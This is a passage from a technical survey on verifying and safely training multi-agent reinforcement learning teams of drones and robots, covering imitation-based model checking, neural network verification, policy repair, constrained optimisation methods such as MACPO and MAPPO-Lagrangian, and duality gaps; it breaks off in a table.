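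Disagreements matter most when drones are close together, and Farooq and Iqbal found that only 7% of disagreements happened with another drone within 2 cells. Counting only those would lower the bound to 0.003 + 200 × 0.021 × 0.07, or about 30%. That is still far above the limit, and it leaves out disagreements that put a drone on a collision course several steps later.

The estimates for the other drones cause a separate problem. Farooq and Iqbal put the error in each pair's collision probability at no more than 0.08 percentage points, based on how much the result moved when they halved the data. The seven-drone team has 21 pairs, so the errors could add up to 1.68 points. Adding that to the 0.41% sum over pairs gives 2.09%, which is above the 1% limit, although Farooq and Iqbal write that the team remains well below it. The five-drone team also exceeds the limit in the worst case, at 0.3%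 + 10 × 0.08% = 1.1%.

The errors are unlikely to all be in the same direction, so these totals are probably too pessimistic. But a guarantee has to cover the worst case, and the assumed error of 0.08 percentage points is almost twice the largest probability for any pair of the seven drones (0.042%). To keep the seven-drone total within 1%, the error per pair would have to be below about 0.03 percentage points.

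Farooq and Iqbal suggest replacing the estimated probabilities with intervals, much as He and Parker did for games. They expect this to raise the bound for five drones from 0.3% to about 0.8%, assuming intervals 0.03 to 0.05 wide. But with 87 samples, even a move that never occurred has a 99% confidence interval about 0.06 wide, so the bound could be higher than 0.8%. The intervals would also not address the gap between trees and networks. Farooq and Iqbal also suggest using contracts about how each drone behaves near the others.

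The simulation is the strongest evidence about the real networks. The five-drone team had a collision in 0.2% of 10,000 runs, or about 20 runs, and the 95% confidence interval extends to about 0.3%. This supports the claim that the team's collision rate stays below 1%, without using trees or a model checker. The simulated rate for seven drones was 0.38%, and the interval would extend to about 0.5% if that also came from 10,000 runs. Both rates are averages over random starting positions in this simulator, so a particular arrangement of drones could still always end in a crash.

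The model is still useful for questions that would take a lot of simulation to answer. An engineer can change the starting positions, for example so that all drones launch from one corner, and check again. Farooq and Iqbal say that this requires no new trees. But 68% of the disagreements happened when a drone had at least three others within message range, so the trees may imitate the networks less well after a crowded launch. The engineer would need to measure again how often the trees and networks agree.

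A designer could also run the decision trees on the drones instead of the networks, so there would be no need to bound the difference between the two. Performance would drop somewhat, since the drones capture all targets in 43.8% of runs in the model built from trees and in 48.2% with the networks. The check would still rely on estimates of how the other drones behave, which is a weakness.

### Verifying the networks themselves

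Direct verification analyses the network's own arithmetic instead of an imitation of the network. *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini, 2026) distinguishes checks of a single decision from checks of whole runs. A single-step check determines whether any input in a given set makes the network choose a forbidden action. For a robot with an obstacle straight ahead, the set might contain every sensor reading within a small error of the true one, and the forbidden action would be driving forward.

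Many policy networks consist of units that pass on a positive number unchanged and turn a negative one into zero. Each unit is therefore either on or off, and once every setting is known, the network reduces to a linear formula. The difficulty is that 40 units have 2^40, or about a trillion, combinations of settings. Checking such a network is NP-hard, which means that no known algorithm avoids exponential time in the worst case.

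Verifiers save time by calculating with ranges. Suppose that two units both receive an input x between 0 and 1 and pass it on unchanged, and that an action is safe as long as the first output minus the second, plus 0.4, is positive. The outputs always cancel, so the true result is 0.4. But a verifier that tracks only the range of each output can only place the result between −0.6 and 1.4, so it can't prove the action safe. If it divides the input range into thirds and treats each separately, the outputs can differ by at most 1/3, so the result is at least 0.06 and the proof succeeds. However, the number of pieces grows quickly with the number of inputs. For a network that reads the drones' raw observation, splitting each of the 14 inputs into thirds would produce about 4.8 million pieces.

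Some tools also map all the inputs that lead to a forbidden action, so that engineers know where the policy fails. Marzari and colleagues compare several of them on a task in which aircraft avoid each other by climbing or descending. An exact method took 6,352 seconds. A probabilistic method called RF-ProVe took 0.3 seconds and found 90.5% of the unsafe region, with an error of 0.06%. An engineer who treated everything outside RF-ProVe's map as safe would overlook almost a tenth of the unsafe region. Another approximate method, PREMAP, covered 90.8% in 12.8 seconds with no error.

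A policy can pass a single-step check in every state and still be unsafe over a whole run. For example, a heavy drone may choose an acceptable action at each step but reach a point where it cannot stop before a wall. A multi-step check has to follow the policy and its surroundings together, so it needs a model of how the drone moves. Marzari and colleagues report that such checks have no standard benchmarks and that the computation they require grows quickly with the length of the run.

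If the states are discrete and few enough, a model checker can work with the network's actual decisions. *COOL-MC* (Gross, 2026) explores the reachable states, following only the action that the network chooses in each one. The resulting Markov chain contains no imitation error. In a test on the maintenance of three road bridges, the chain had 27,856 states, compared with 156,579 in the full model. The program took 51 seconds to calculate that, under the trained policy, the probability of at least one bridge failing within 20 years was 3.55%. The best possible policy would reduce this to zero.

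COOL-MC requires a memoryless policy, but the drone networks remember earlier steps. The bridge test also used a single network to choose the actions for all three bridges, rather than a team of separate decision-makers. In principle, the method could handle several memoryless networks by running each one in every joint state, but state explosion would limit the size of the team.

### Pair-by-pair proofs for moving robots

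Dong, Omidshafiei and Everett (2024), in *Collision Avoidance Verification of Multiagent Systems with Learned Policies*, work backwards from a collision. Their method, ReBAR, describes two robots by their relative position, so a collision is a small square around zero. It computes which relative positions could lead into that square at the next step under the robots' own networks. An optimiser runs once for each of several directions, and each solution rules out part of the plane. The remaining polygon contains every dangerous relative position and perhaps some harmless ones.

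If the polygon lies entirely inside the collision square, only robots that are already colliding can collide at the next step. By induction, robots that start apart stay apart for runs of any length. If the polygon extends beyond the square, the method has not proved safety for every start, but the robots can use the polygon as a warning zone during operation. Checking it takes less than 2 milliseconds per pair.

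The pairwise step is sounder than in the drone study. The networks receive the positions of all robots, and the optimiser allows the robots outside the pair to be anywhere in the permitted space instead of estimating their behaviour from samples. The proof for each pair therefore holds whatever the other robots do, and because every collision involves some pair, proving all pairs safe covers the whole team. The corridor example, in which a robot could avoid either neighbour but not both, is different because the pairwise analysis there showed only that the robot had some way to avoid each neighbour. Here the policies are fixed, and the analysis covers what they actually do.

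Dong and colleagues first tested two robots whose networks imitated a standard collision-avoidance rule. The networks had low error in training, but in 11 seconds ReBAR found an unsafe region that included cases 2 million random simulations had missed. For teams of up to ten robots, checking each pair took 200 to 320 seconds. Ten robots form 45 pairs, so checking them all takes about four hours on one computer, or a few minutes if enough computers share the work.

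The ten robots in that experiment had not learned to avoid each other, so it shows how the method scales but does not certify a safe team. ReBAR also needs exact linear equations for the robots' movement and a bound on the sensor error. Every robot must receive measurements of the whole team, so the method does not apply to drones that see only their surroundings.

### When every agent behaves and the team still fails

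Policies with memory are even harder to check, because the same observation can lead to different actions depending on what happened before. A recurrent network stores its memory in a list of numbers called the hidden state. *Probabilistic Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks for Single and Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Marzari and Marchesini, 2026) estimates what share of the possible hidden states would make an agent choose the wrong action in a given situation.

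Most possible hidden states, the numbers that serve as a network's memory, never occur in practice. Marzari and Marchesini record the hidden states that occur during training and use them to train a second network, a classifier, to recognise which ones can arise in a given situation. Their method, RNN-ProVe, draws random hidden states, keeps those the classifier accepts, and calculates what share of them lead to the wrong action. For one robot on a 4 × 4 grid, an exact calculation put this share at 1.44%. RNN-ProVe gave 1.42% in 0.03 seconds, while sampling without the classifier gave 23.87%.

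The method has a statistical error margin. To get within 5 percentage points at 99.9% confidence, with a classifier that is right 99% of the time, it needs about 10,400 accepted samples and an equally large test of the classifier. The margin treats a classifier error of 1% as an error of 1 point in the final result, which may understate the error. On a 16 × 16 grid, the classifier was wrong in 1.64% of test cases. At the same error rate, it could falsely accept up to 1,640 of 100,000 random hidden states. It accepted only 12,775, so as many as 13% of those could be wrong, compared with a stated margin of 4.7 points.

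In the team experiment, two robots have to push a large box together, and each sees only the cell in front of it. Marzari and Marchesini checked whether each robot pushes when it stands in front of the box. On a 20 × 20 grid, the estimated share of wrong decisions was 1.73%, with a margin of 2.12 points, so the true share could be between zero and 3.85%. This percentage gives every hidden state equal weight, however often the robots enter it in practice, so it is not a failure rate per mission.

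To apply RNN-ProVe to teams, Marzari and Marchesini define a team as free of violations if each agent meets its own condition, and they check the agents separately. This works for the box, because if both robots push whenever they are in position, they push together. It does not work for every condition. If each vehicle at the junction must never enter while the other is inside, both can enter an empty junction at the same moment and crash, even though each has met its condition.

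Checking each agent separately is enough only if the individual conditions together imply the team's safety property in every joint state. At the junction, adding a rule that gives priority to the vehicle on the right achieves this. The designer has to write these conditions, and no analysis of the separate networks can show that they are correct. Marzari and colleagues list the question of when agent-by-agent checks suffice as an open problem.

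RNN-ProVe gives the team the score of its worst agent, which raises a similar difficulty. If ten agents each have a 2% chance of making a wrong choice, the team's score is 2%, but the chance that at least one of them makes a wrong choice is about 18% if their errors are independent, and up to 20% if they are not. The union bound used in the drone study is the safer way to combine these probabilities.

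*Testing for Coordination Failures in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Gross, Betten and Spieker, 2026) defines a coordination failure as one that occurs when each agent picks the best action by its own estimate but the actions are incompatible. Its method, DisQ, looks for these failures by comparing the agents' predictions of total reward. Agents that share a reward should make similar predictions from the same state, so if one predicts 100 points and another 20, they have probably misjudged what they will do together. DisQ therefore runs tests only from starting states where the predictions differ widely.

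In one task, DisQ found 1,008 failures in 4,444 runs, whereas random testing found 1,250 in 25,000. It brought no improvement in another task, where the starting state had little effect on the outcome. The tests counted a run as a failure if its reward was unusually low, so some failures may have had causes other than coordination. Without changes, DisQ would not work on the drone team, because the standard form of the drones' training algorithm uses one shared predictor, so there would be no disagreement between predictors to measure.

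### Repairing a team that fails

A failed check can point to the cause. When the drones missed the requirement on dividing up roles, Farooq and Iqbal looked at the relevant parts of the trees. The decisions depended mainly on the distance to the nearest target and the number of drones in message range, and nothing recorded which drone was responsible for which target. They suggest adding that information and retraining the networks.

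A safety failure in the model needs a further test, because drones controlled by the trees may crash where drones controlled by the networks would not. An engineer can run the networks from the same starting positions. If the drones avoid the collision, the model is wrong and needs better trees. If they still crash, the failure is a real counterexample that the engineer can use to correct the policy.

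Gangopadhyay, Dasgupta and Dey (2023), in *Counterexample-Guided Policy Refinement in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, repair teams that have already been trained. They turn each safety rule into a number that becomes negative when the team breaks the rule, such as the distance between two robots minus the minimum allowed. A search program then varies the starting conditions to make this number as small as possible, using earlier results to decide where to look next. It records every run that breaks a rule as a counterexample.

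Correcting a violation of one rule can cause a violation of another. In a small example by Gangopadhyay and colleagues, a robot is about to step onto a burning cell. If it moves up instead, it avoids the fire but enters the same cell as its teammate. Training that penalises only entering the fire can produce this mistake. They therefore penalise breaking any rule, and the robot learns to wait one step and then move up.

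The repair begins by training a helper policy on only the failed runs, to look for a safe way to reach the goal. The program then shifts the original policy towards the helper's actions, but only where it estimates that the change is an improvement. For failed runs with no safe route to the goal, further training rewards only staying safe from the last step before the violation onward.

| Team | Failed runs found | Left after looking for safe routes | Left after training for safety alone |
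|---|---|---|---|
| Two walking robots carrying a package | 156 | 8 | 0 |
| Three cars driving in a platoon | 96 | 5 | 0 |
| Four-legged robot with each leg as an agent | 185 | 32 | 10 |

Gangopadhyay and colleagues also trained new policies from scratch with penalties for violations, which took longer than the repair and corrected fewer failures. After the repair, 200 further searches on the walking robots found no new violations. This is good evidence but not proof, and they name formal verification of the repaired policies as future work. For the drones, that would mean training new trees, since the old ones imitate the networks from before the repair, and then checking the five-drone team again, which would take another 52 minutes.

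The repair can also reduce performance. Where the walking robots had no safe way forward, they learned to stand still and balance the package, so they stayed safe but did not deliver it. The four-legged robot's ten remaining unsafe runs all began in states that were already unsafe. No change to the policy can correct those runs, so the designer has to keep the robot from starting in such states.

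## Robot teams trained under an average-cost limit

Farooq and Iqbal's drones trained without a limit on collisions. In *Multi-Agent Constrained Policy Optimisation*, Gu, Kuba and colleagues (2021) introduced what became the two standard methods for training teams under a cost limit. MACPO restricts each update so that the estimated cost stays within its limit. MAPPO-Lagrangian subtracts a penalty for cost and adjusts the penalty's size during training. The journal version is *Safe multi-agent reinforcement learning for multi-robot control* (2023). Researchers in 2026 still compare new methods with both, although several newer methods perform better.

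All agents share one reward, but each agent has its own costs and its own limits. An agent's cost at each step depends only on the state and its own action, so other agents can affect its cost only at later steps, by changing the state. At the junction, a designer would therefore assign the cost of a collision one step after both vehicles enter, when the state shows both inside. The limits apply to the expected discounted total of each cost.

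### Measuring what each action adds

An advantage measures how much better an action is than the policy's usual behaviour. Let Q(s, a) be the team's expected total reward if it takes the joint action a in state s and then follows its current policies. Let V(s) be the average of Q over the joint actions those policies might produce in state s. The advantage is A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s). Cost advantages are defined the same way, with costs in place of rewards.

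For example, two drivers at the line might each advance with probability one half, with these expected total rewards:

| | B advances | B waits |
|---|---|---|
| A advances | 0 | 8 |
| A waits | 8 | 4 |

The average is 5, so the advantage of A waiting while B advances is 3. To divide this between the drivers, Gu and colleagues put the agents in an order and use an identity from earlier work:

A(s, a_1, …, a_n) = A_1(s, a_1) + A_2(s, a_1, a_2) + … + A_n(s, a_1, …, a_n).

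Each term is the gain from one agent's action, given the actions of the agents before it and averaged over the possible actions of the agents after it. If A waits, the expected reward is 6, the average of 8 and 4, so A contributes 1. If B then advances, the reward rises from 6 to 8, so B contributes 2.

Agents that change their policies at the same time can lower the team's reward. Under the old policies, waiting has an advantage of 1 for each driver. If both switch to waiting, the expected reward falls from 5 to 4. But if A switches first and B takes this into account, B advances and the team gets 8. MACPO therefore updates one agent at a time, in random order, and each agent allows for the changes that earlier agents have made.

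Advantages describe the old policies, so they become unreliable after a large change. In the example, both drivers could safely have lowered their probability of advancing from 1/2 to 1/3, which would have raised the expected reward to 5.33. A trust region limits how far a policy may move in one update. Gu and colleagues measure this distance with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero for identical policies and, for small changes, grows roughly with the square of the change. If a driver lowers the probability of advancing from 0.5 to 0.4, the divergence is about 0.02.

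### The cost bound and the theorem

Gu and colleagues state the following bound on the expected cost J_i of agent i after an update:

J_i(new) ≤ J_i(old) + L_i + ν_i × (D_1 + … + D_n).

L_i is the change in cost that agent i's own cost advantages predict for its new policy. D_h is the KL divergence between agent h's old and new policies, in the state where it is largest. The penalty coefficient is

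ν_i = 4γ × max|A_i| / (1 − γ)²,

where max|A_i| is the largest cost advantage of agent i, ignoring its sign.

In the theoretical version of the algorithm, an agent may only choose a policy that keeps the right-hand side within its own limit. It must also leave room for the others, so before each agent's turn the algorithm divides every other agent's remaining margin by that other agent's coefficient and takes the smallest result as the maximum step. If one agent is exactly at its limit, the agents before it in the order cannot change in that round.

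The theorem guarantees that the team's expected reward never falls from one update to the next and that every agent's expected cost stays within its limit. It assumes that the advantages are known exactly for every state and action and that each update solves the restricted problem exactly. The proof also requires starting policies that already meet the limits, although a comment in the pseudocode allows unsafe ones.

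The cost half of the theorem has a more serious problem, because L_i leaves out how the other agents' new policies affect agent i. Suppose vehicle A is parked and cannot influence whether B hits it. All of A's cost advantages are then zero, so L_A and ν_A are zero too, and the bound implies that A's expected cost cannot rise. But it does rise if B becomes more likely to drive into A. A positive coefficient would not fix this in general, because as the change in B's policy gets smaller, the divergence shrinks with the square of the change, while the effect on A's cost shrinks only in proportion to it.

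A single cost shared by the team avoids the problem, because its advantage function can be divided among successive agents in the same way as the reward's. Zheng and colleagues describe MACPO with a shared cost. *Provably Efficient Generalized Lagrangian Policy Optimization for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Ding, Wei and colleagues, 2023) also lists the work of Gu and colleagues among studies that lack theoretical guarantees, but does not give this counterexample.

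### Why practice departs from the theorem

Even where the bound holds, it allows only tiny policy updates. With a discount factor of 0.99 and a maximum advantage of 1, the coefficient is 4 × 0.99 / 0.01² = 39,600. If an agent's expected cost is 0.1 below its limit and L_i is zero, the divergences can total at most 0.1 / 39,600, or about 0.0000025. A driver who advances with probability 0.5 could change that to about 0.499. The maximum advantage could also be much larger than 1, because the discounted total cost can reach 100 if every unsafe time step costs 1. The allowed updates would then be even smaller.

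MACPO replaces the exact procedure with approximations.

| Theoretical algorithm | MACPO in practice |
|---|---|
| Limits the largest divergence in any state | Limits the average divergence over sampled states to 0.0065 in locomotion tasks and 0.001 in robot-arm tasks |
| Includes the coefficient ν in the reward objective and the cost limits | Leaves it out |
| Uses exact advantages | Estimates them from sampled runs with neural networks |
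| Searches all permitted policies | Treats reward and cost as linear, and divergence as quadratic, near the current policy |
| Needs a safe starting policy | Can start from an unsafe one |

A divergence of 0.0065 lets the same driver move from 0.5 to about 0.44. With a coefficient of 39,600, that divergence would add 257 to the bound on expected cost, while the limits in the experiments range from 0.2 to 30. The theorem therefore gives no useful guarantee for steps of this size.

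In a small example of the simplified problem, the policy has two parameters and a maximum step length of 1. Reward rises by 1 for each unit of either parameter, cost rises by 1 for each unit of the first parameter only, and the current cost is 0.2 below its limit. Without the cost limit, the best step is (0.71, 0.71), which raises cost by 0.71. With the limit, the best step is (0.2, 0.98), and the predicted gain in reward falls from 1.41 to 1.18.

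If the policy is instead 1.5 above its limit, no single step of length 1 can bring it back within the limit. MACPO then ignores reward and takes the step (−1, 0), which lowers cost as fast as possible. In the normal case, it tests the step on the sampled data and shortens it until the estimates show a gain in reward and an acceptable cost. Those estimates can be wrong, so a policy may still exceed its limit after the update.

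### Adjusting a penalty weight

MACPO needs information about a matrix of second derivatives whose size grows with the square of the number of policy parameters. MAPPO-Lagrangian avoids this by building on MAPPO, a multi-agent version of proximal policy optimisation. MAPPO keeps updates small by removing the incentive to change an action's probability by more than a set proportion, here 20%.

Each agent subtracts λ times its cost advantage from the reward advantage. The Lagrange multiplier λ acts as a price for violating the limit, as Kushwaha and colleagues explain. The usual rule for updating it is

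λ_new = max(0, λ_old + η × (J_C − c)),

where J_C is the measured cost, c is the limit and η is a learning rate.

The team from the earlier example can cross the junction slowly, without collisions, or quickly, with collisions in 40% of runs. Collisions are limited to 10% of runs, and η = 10. The fast way earns 1.8 points more, so it is better as long as 1.8 − 0.4λ is positive.

| Update | λ before | 1.8 − 0.4λ | Choice | Collision rate | λ after |
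|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1.8 | Fast | 40% | 3 |
| 2 | 3 | 0.6 | Fast | 40% | 6 |
| 3 | 6 | −0.6 | Slow | 0% | 5 |
| 4 | 5 | −0.2 | Slow | 0% | 4 |
| 5 | 4 | 0.2 | Fast | 40% | 7 |

The multiplier then cycles through 7, 6, 5 and 4. The team drives fast in one round out of four, so its average collision rate is exactly 10%. But an engineer who stops training at any round in this cycle gets a policy that is either too dangerous or too slow. Neural-network policies change more gradually, which makes the swings smaller but doesn't necessarily remove them.

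Gu and colleagues give every agent its own multipliers. Their pseudocode resets these to zero at the start of each agent's turn and then makes five updates with a learning rate of 0.001. If the excess cost is 1 at each update, the multiplier reaches only 0.005, which would barely affect the policy. The published settings list a "Lagrangian coefficient" of 0.78, which is probably the multiplier's starting value in the actual program.

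### Tests on simulated robots

Gu and colleagues tested both methods in two physics simulators, MuJoCo and Robosuite. In most tasks, the agents are parts of one robot. For example, two agents may each control four leg joints.

| Task | Agents | What costs 1 per step | Cost limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant, a four-legged robot | 2 or 4 | Coming within 1.8 m of a wall, or falling over | 0.2 |
| ManyAgent Ant, a chain of ant-like segments | 2, 3 or 6 | The same | 1 |
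| HalfCheetah, a two-legged runner | 2, 3 or 6 | Coming within 9 m of a moving bomb | 5 |
| Two arms inserting a peg into a hole | 2 or 14 | Moving the peg too close to a forbidden area | 30 |

Runs lasted 1,000 steps for the locomotion tasks and 2,000 for the arms. Gu and colleagues repeated the training with five random seeds and compared their methods with three that ignore cost: IPPO, which trains agents independently; MAPPO, which gives them a shared reward predictor; and HAPPO, which updates them one at a time.

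MACPO and MAPPO-Lagrangian began with unsafe policies but soon brought costs down to zero or nearly zero in every task. The other three methods went far over the limits. MACPO reduced cost more steadily. MAPPO-Lagrangian was less precise early in training but usually earned more reward, and on the Ant tasks it earned more than MAPPO. No method exceeded HAPPO's reward on any task. Gu and colleagues published these results as learning curves, without final numbers or training times, so the loss of reward is hard to quantify.

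These tasks require coordination because separately controlled legs have to keep one body upright, but the dangers are mostly walls and bombs. The experiments provide little evidence about separate robots that endanger each other, and the cost bound fails in that case.

### Later comparisons and successors

*Co2PO* (Patel and Truong, 2026) compared the methods on tasks in which several agents control a robot that must not go too fast. The table gives averages over these tasks, with three random seeds each. The return is the total reward of the best policy that met the cost limit at any evaluation during training.

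| Method | Best return within the limit | Final cost | Highest cost at any evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAPPO | 866 | 525 | 855 |
| HAPPO | 1,023 | 536 | 792 |
| MACPO | 738 | 6.9 | 79 |
| MAPPO-Lagrangian | 1,593 | 1.5 | 2 |
| Co2PO | 1,709 | 12.3 | 231 |

MAPPO-Lagrangian earned more than twice as much reward as MACPO and had lower costs, even though MACPO enforces its limit more strictly in theory. Patel and Truong's method, Co2PO, also uses a multiplier but lets agents warn each other. Each agent predicts whether danger is near and, if so, posts its position, its intentions and whether it will give way, so that the others can take this into account. Co2PO earned 7% more reward than MAPPO-Lagrangian, but its costs during training peaked more than a hundred times higher, so it suits simulators better than physical robots. It also needs a communication channel after training. In a second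 group of tasks, where agents move towards several goals among hazards, Patel and Truong report that no method had met the limit by the end of training.

Zheng and colleagues tested a shared danger with their three load-carrying robots. The load must reach a goal without touching an obstacle. After 15 million simulation steps of training, these were the results with one obstacle, averaged over six random seeds:

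| Method | Reached the goal | Avoided contact | Did both |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAPPO | 75.7% | 10.4% | 8.8% |
| MACPO | 0% | 9.1% | 0% |
| MAPPO-Lagrangian | 33.9% | 33.4% | 7.0% |
| SafeDiSTL | 42.2% | 82.0% | 35.6% |

MAPPO-Lagrangian avoided contact three times as often as MAPPO, but it delivered the load without contact slightly less often. In most of its contact-free runs, the load never arrived.

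SafeDiSTL improves on this by dividing the cost according to each robot's influence. It simulates the whole run with differentiable equations and calculates how strongly each robot's action at each step affected the worst violation. If the influences are 6, 3 and 1, and a bump adds 0.2 to the team's cost, training assigns the robots costs of 0.36, 0.18 and 0.06, which still average 0.2. The multiplier responds to the undivided team cost.

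The method measures the size of a robot's influence but not its direction, so it can also assign a large cost to a robot that steered the load away from the obstacle. Zheng and colleagues add that suitable derivatives may be hard to obtain when robots make a lot of physical contact. SafeDiSTL also used a different cost formula from the other methods, so the way it divides cost among robots may not explain the whole improvement. With three obstacles, SafeDiSTL succeeded safely in only 3.5% of runs, compared with 2.2% for MAPPO-Lagrangian.

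In a traffic simulation, six agents controlled how many vehicles entered a shared city centre. SafeDiSTL completed 71% as many trips as MAPPO, while MACPO reached 48% and MAPPO-Lagrangian 43%. All three reduced overcrowding to a similar level. In a third task, four agents had to stay close enough to communicate while they moved through narrow gaps. MAPPO-Lagrangian kept the group connected in 57% of runs and SafeDiSTL in 55%, a difference well within the variation between seeds.

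*Multi-Agent First Order Constrained Optimization in Policy Space* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2023) introduces a successor that uses only first derivatives. *Safe Multiagent Learning With Soft Constrained Policy Optimization in Real Robot Control* (Gu, Huang and colleagues) extends constrained team learning from simulators to physical robots. *Vulnerability Analysis for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Zhu, Jiang and Kong, 2026) finds that small errors in what trained agents observe can raise safety costs with almost no change in reward.

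### Whether multipliers can find the best team policy

A multiplier method searches for the λ that minimises the best penalised score. This minimum is never below the true constrained optimum, and the difference between them is the duality gap. In the junction example, the minimum occurs at λ = 4.5, where driving fast and driving slowly both score 4.5 × 0.1 = 0.45. The true optimum is to drive fast in a quarter of runs, which earns 0.25 × 1.8 = 0.45, so the gap is zero.

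*Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* (2019) proves that this holds for single agents in general, because a single agent can always mix two policies. If one policy spends all its time in the left aisle of a warehouse and another spends all its time in the right, there is also a policy that splits its time between the aisles in any given proportion. Rewards and costs change in proportion to the mix.

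Agents that choose independently cannot mix their joint behaviour so freely. In *On the Duality Gap of Constrained Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Chen, Huang and Zhou (2024) proved that the duality gap can be positive for such teams. Their example is equivalent to two robots that carry a load together and earn 1 point at each step if they choose the same aisle. They must choose the left aisle together in at least 1/16 of steps and the right aisle together in at least 1/16. The discount factor is 1/2, so one point at every step is worth 2 in total.

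If the robots choose independently, their best strategy is for each to choose the left aisle with probability 1/4 or for each to do so with probability 3/4. At 1/4, both choose left in 1/16 of steps and both choose right in 9/16, so their choices match in 10/16 of steps and they earn 1.25. If they could toss a shared coin, their choices would always match, and they would earn 2 while using both aisles equally. The multiplier calculation also gives 2, so the gap between it and the best independent strategy is 0.75.

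When Chen and colleagues ran a multiplier method on this example, the team alternated between always choosing left and always choosing right, each of which violates one of the two requirements. Their general theorem guarantees only that a weighted total of the violations falls to about twice the gap, no matter how long training continues. They also show that a gap appears exactly when every optimal joint policy requires the agents to coordinate their random choices.

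This result applies to methods that search for a multiplier for the whole problem. MACPO instead solves a small approximate problem for one agent at a time, and that problem has no gap if some permitted step lies strictly within the limits. But a series of good local steps may still lead to a poor team policy. Chen and colleagues point out that no known polynomial-time algorithm solves the general team problem, although both the single-agent problem with limits and the cooperative team problem without them can be solved in polynomial time.

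Chen and colleagues also analysed a method without multipliers. It improves reward when the team meets all the requirements, and otherwise works on one that the team is violating. Neither this method nor the multiplier method is always better. On the aisle example, the method without multipliers came close to the best independent policies and met both requirements after about 2,500 updates. In a second example, it never met the requirement from some starting points, while the multiplier method found the best policy in one update.

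### Responses to the duality gap

*Coordination Graphs for Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives each agent its own multiplier. It still cites the proof for single agents when it takes the gap to be zero under one of its assumptions. The aisle example shows that this proof does not automatically apply to agents that choose independently.

*A Strong Duality Result for Constrained POMDPs with Multiple Cooperative Agents* (2023) and its extension, *Cooperative Multi-Agent Constrained POMDPs* (2023), prove a zero gap for cooperative teams with partial observations. Their proofs require a convex set of policies, meaning that any mixture of two permitted policies must also be permitted. In the aisle example, mixing "both left" and "both right" requires a shared coin. The results are therefore compatible with those of Chen and colleagues if the agents can make a random choice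 together before a run. This could be as simple as storing the same list of random numbers in each robot before it sets off.

Another approach is to train a policy that takes the current multipliers as an extra input, and to keep updating the multipliers during operation. *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2021) proposes this because even the best multiplier may not identify the best policy. In the junction example, at λ = 4.5, driving fast every time scores as well as the correct mixture but causes four times as many collisions as the limit allows.

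*Cooperative Multi-Agent Assignment over Stochastic Graphs via Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2025) applies this to teams that have to visit several areas. When the agents neglect an area, its multiplier rises until they go there. In the aisle example, shared multipliers would replace the coin, because both robots would switch aisles at the same time. The method works well for visits, because a late visit can make up for a missed one. It is less suitable for collisions, because the team may behave dangerously for a while and then compensate by being too cautious.

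The agents also need to agree on the multipliers, which they do in *Scalable Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via State Augmentation and Consensus* (2026) by repeatedly exchanging estimates with their neighbours. The remaining constraint violation shrinks with more rounds of exchange, a better-connected network, smaller multiplier steps and more flexible policies. The experiments used a fixed step size, so the multipliers settled near the best values without fully converging.

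A team can also accept the gap and try to bound the total error. *A Distributed Primal-Dual Method for Constrained Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning with General Parameterization* (2024) adds to this total the error from representing policies with a limited set of parameters. The team's error is at most the sum of the individual errors, so ten agents with an error of 0.01 each could have a joint error as high as 0.1. For very large groups, *Mean-Field Approximation of Cooperative Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning (CMARL)* (Mondal, Aggarwal and Ukkusuri, 2024) replaces the individual agents with a description of the whole population, so the task can be approximated as a problem for a single decision-maker.

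Ding and colleagues prove a stronger learning result, but for two opponents instead of a team. Each player's state changes independently of the other's actions, and a joint limit applies to the sum of their costs. Both the total violation and the total shortfall in performance grow with the square root of the number of episodes, so after 100 times as many episodes, the average violation per episode is about ten times smaller. However, safe episodes cancel out unsafe ones in the total violation, so a low total does not rule out serious violations in individual episodes.

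## Robot teams trained for zero violations

A limit on average violations permits some collisions if it is above zero. *Solving Multi-Agent Safe Optimal Control with Distributed Epigraph Form MARL* (Zhang, So and colleagues, 2025) introduced Def-MARL, a method for training teams in which no violation is acceptable. Each robot i has a function h_i of its observations that is positive when the robot is unsafe, such as when another robot is too close. The team must keep every h_i at or below zero at every step. Subject to that constraint, it minimises a total task cost, such as the robots' distances from their goals added up over time.

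### Why multipliers struggle when the limit is zero

A designer can train such a team with a Lagrange multiplier by assigning a safety cost of max(0, h) at each step and setting the limit on the total to zero. The total can't go below zero, so the multiplier λ can rise but never fall.

In the earlier junction example, fast crossing earned 1.8 points more than slow crossing but caused collisions in 40% of runs. With a limit of zero and the same learning rate of 10, the multiplier λ rises from 0 to 4 and then to 8. Slow crossing now scores better, so collisions stop and, with none left to raise it, λ stays at 8. But neural-network policies choose actions partly at random during training, so a few violations usually persist. If 1% of runs still contain a collision, λ rises by 100 over the next 1,000 updates.

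The correction after each violation grows in proportion to the multiplier λ, so a rare collision can eventually outweigh everything the team has learned about its task. *Convergence and sample complexity of natural policy gradient primal-dual methods* (2022) proves that the best multiplier is finite, but the proof assumes that some policy keeps its safety cost strictly below the limit. The proof does not apply here because the limit is zero and safety costs cannot be negative.

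If the multiplier is updated too slowly, the result depends mainly on its starting value. Zhang and colleagues found this problem in the official MAPPO-Lagrangian code, which uses a learning rate of only 0.0000001. They also tried multiplier training with a measure of the worst violation that is negative for safe runs. Negative values could in principle lower λ, but it kept rising in their test, so non-negative costs may be only part of the problem.

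### The epigraph form

Let J(π) be the total task cost of a joint policy π, and let h(π) be the worst violation by any robot at any step. The original problem is to minimise J(π) subject to h(π) ≤ 0. Def-MARL adds a variable z that acts as a ceiling on the task cost:

minimise z, subject to h(π) ≤ 0 and J(π) ≤ z.

The lowest possible ceiling equals the lowest cost of any safe policy, so both problems have the same solution. The name comes from geometry, where the epigraph of a function is the set of points on or above its graph.

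Both conditions hold exactly when the larger of h(π) and J(π) − z is at most zero. This splits the problem into two parts. The inner problem is to find the policy that minimises max{h(π), J(π) − z} for a fixed z. The outer problem is to find the smallest z for which that minimum is at most zero.

Suppose two robots have to pass a shelf and have three candidate policies.

| Policy | Task cost | Robot 1's worst h | Robot 2's worst h |
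|---|---|---|---|
| Rush | 4 | 2 (hits the shelf) | −1 |
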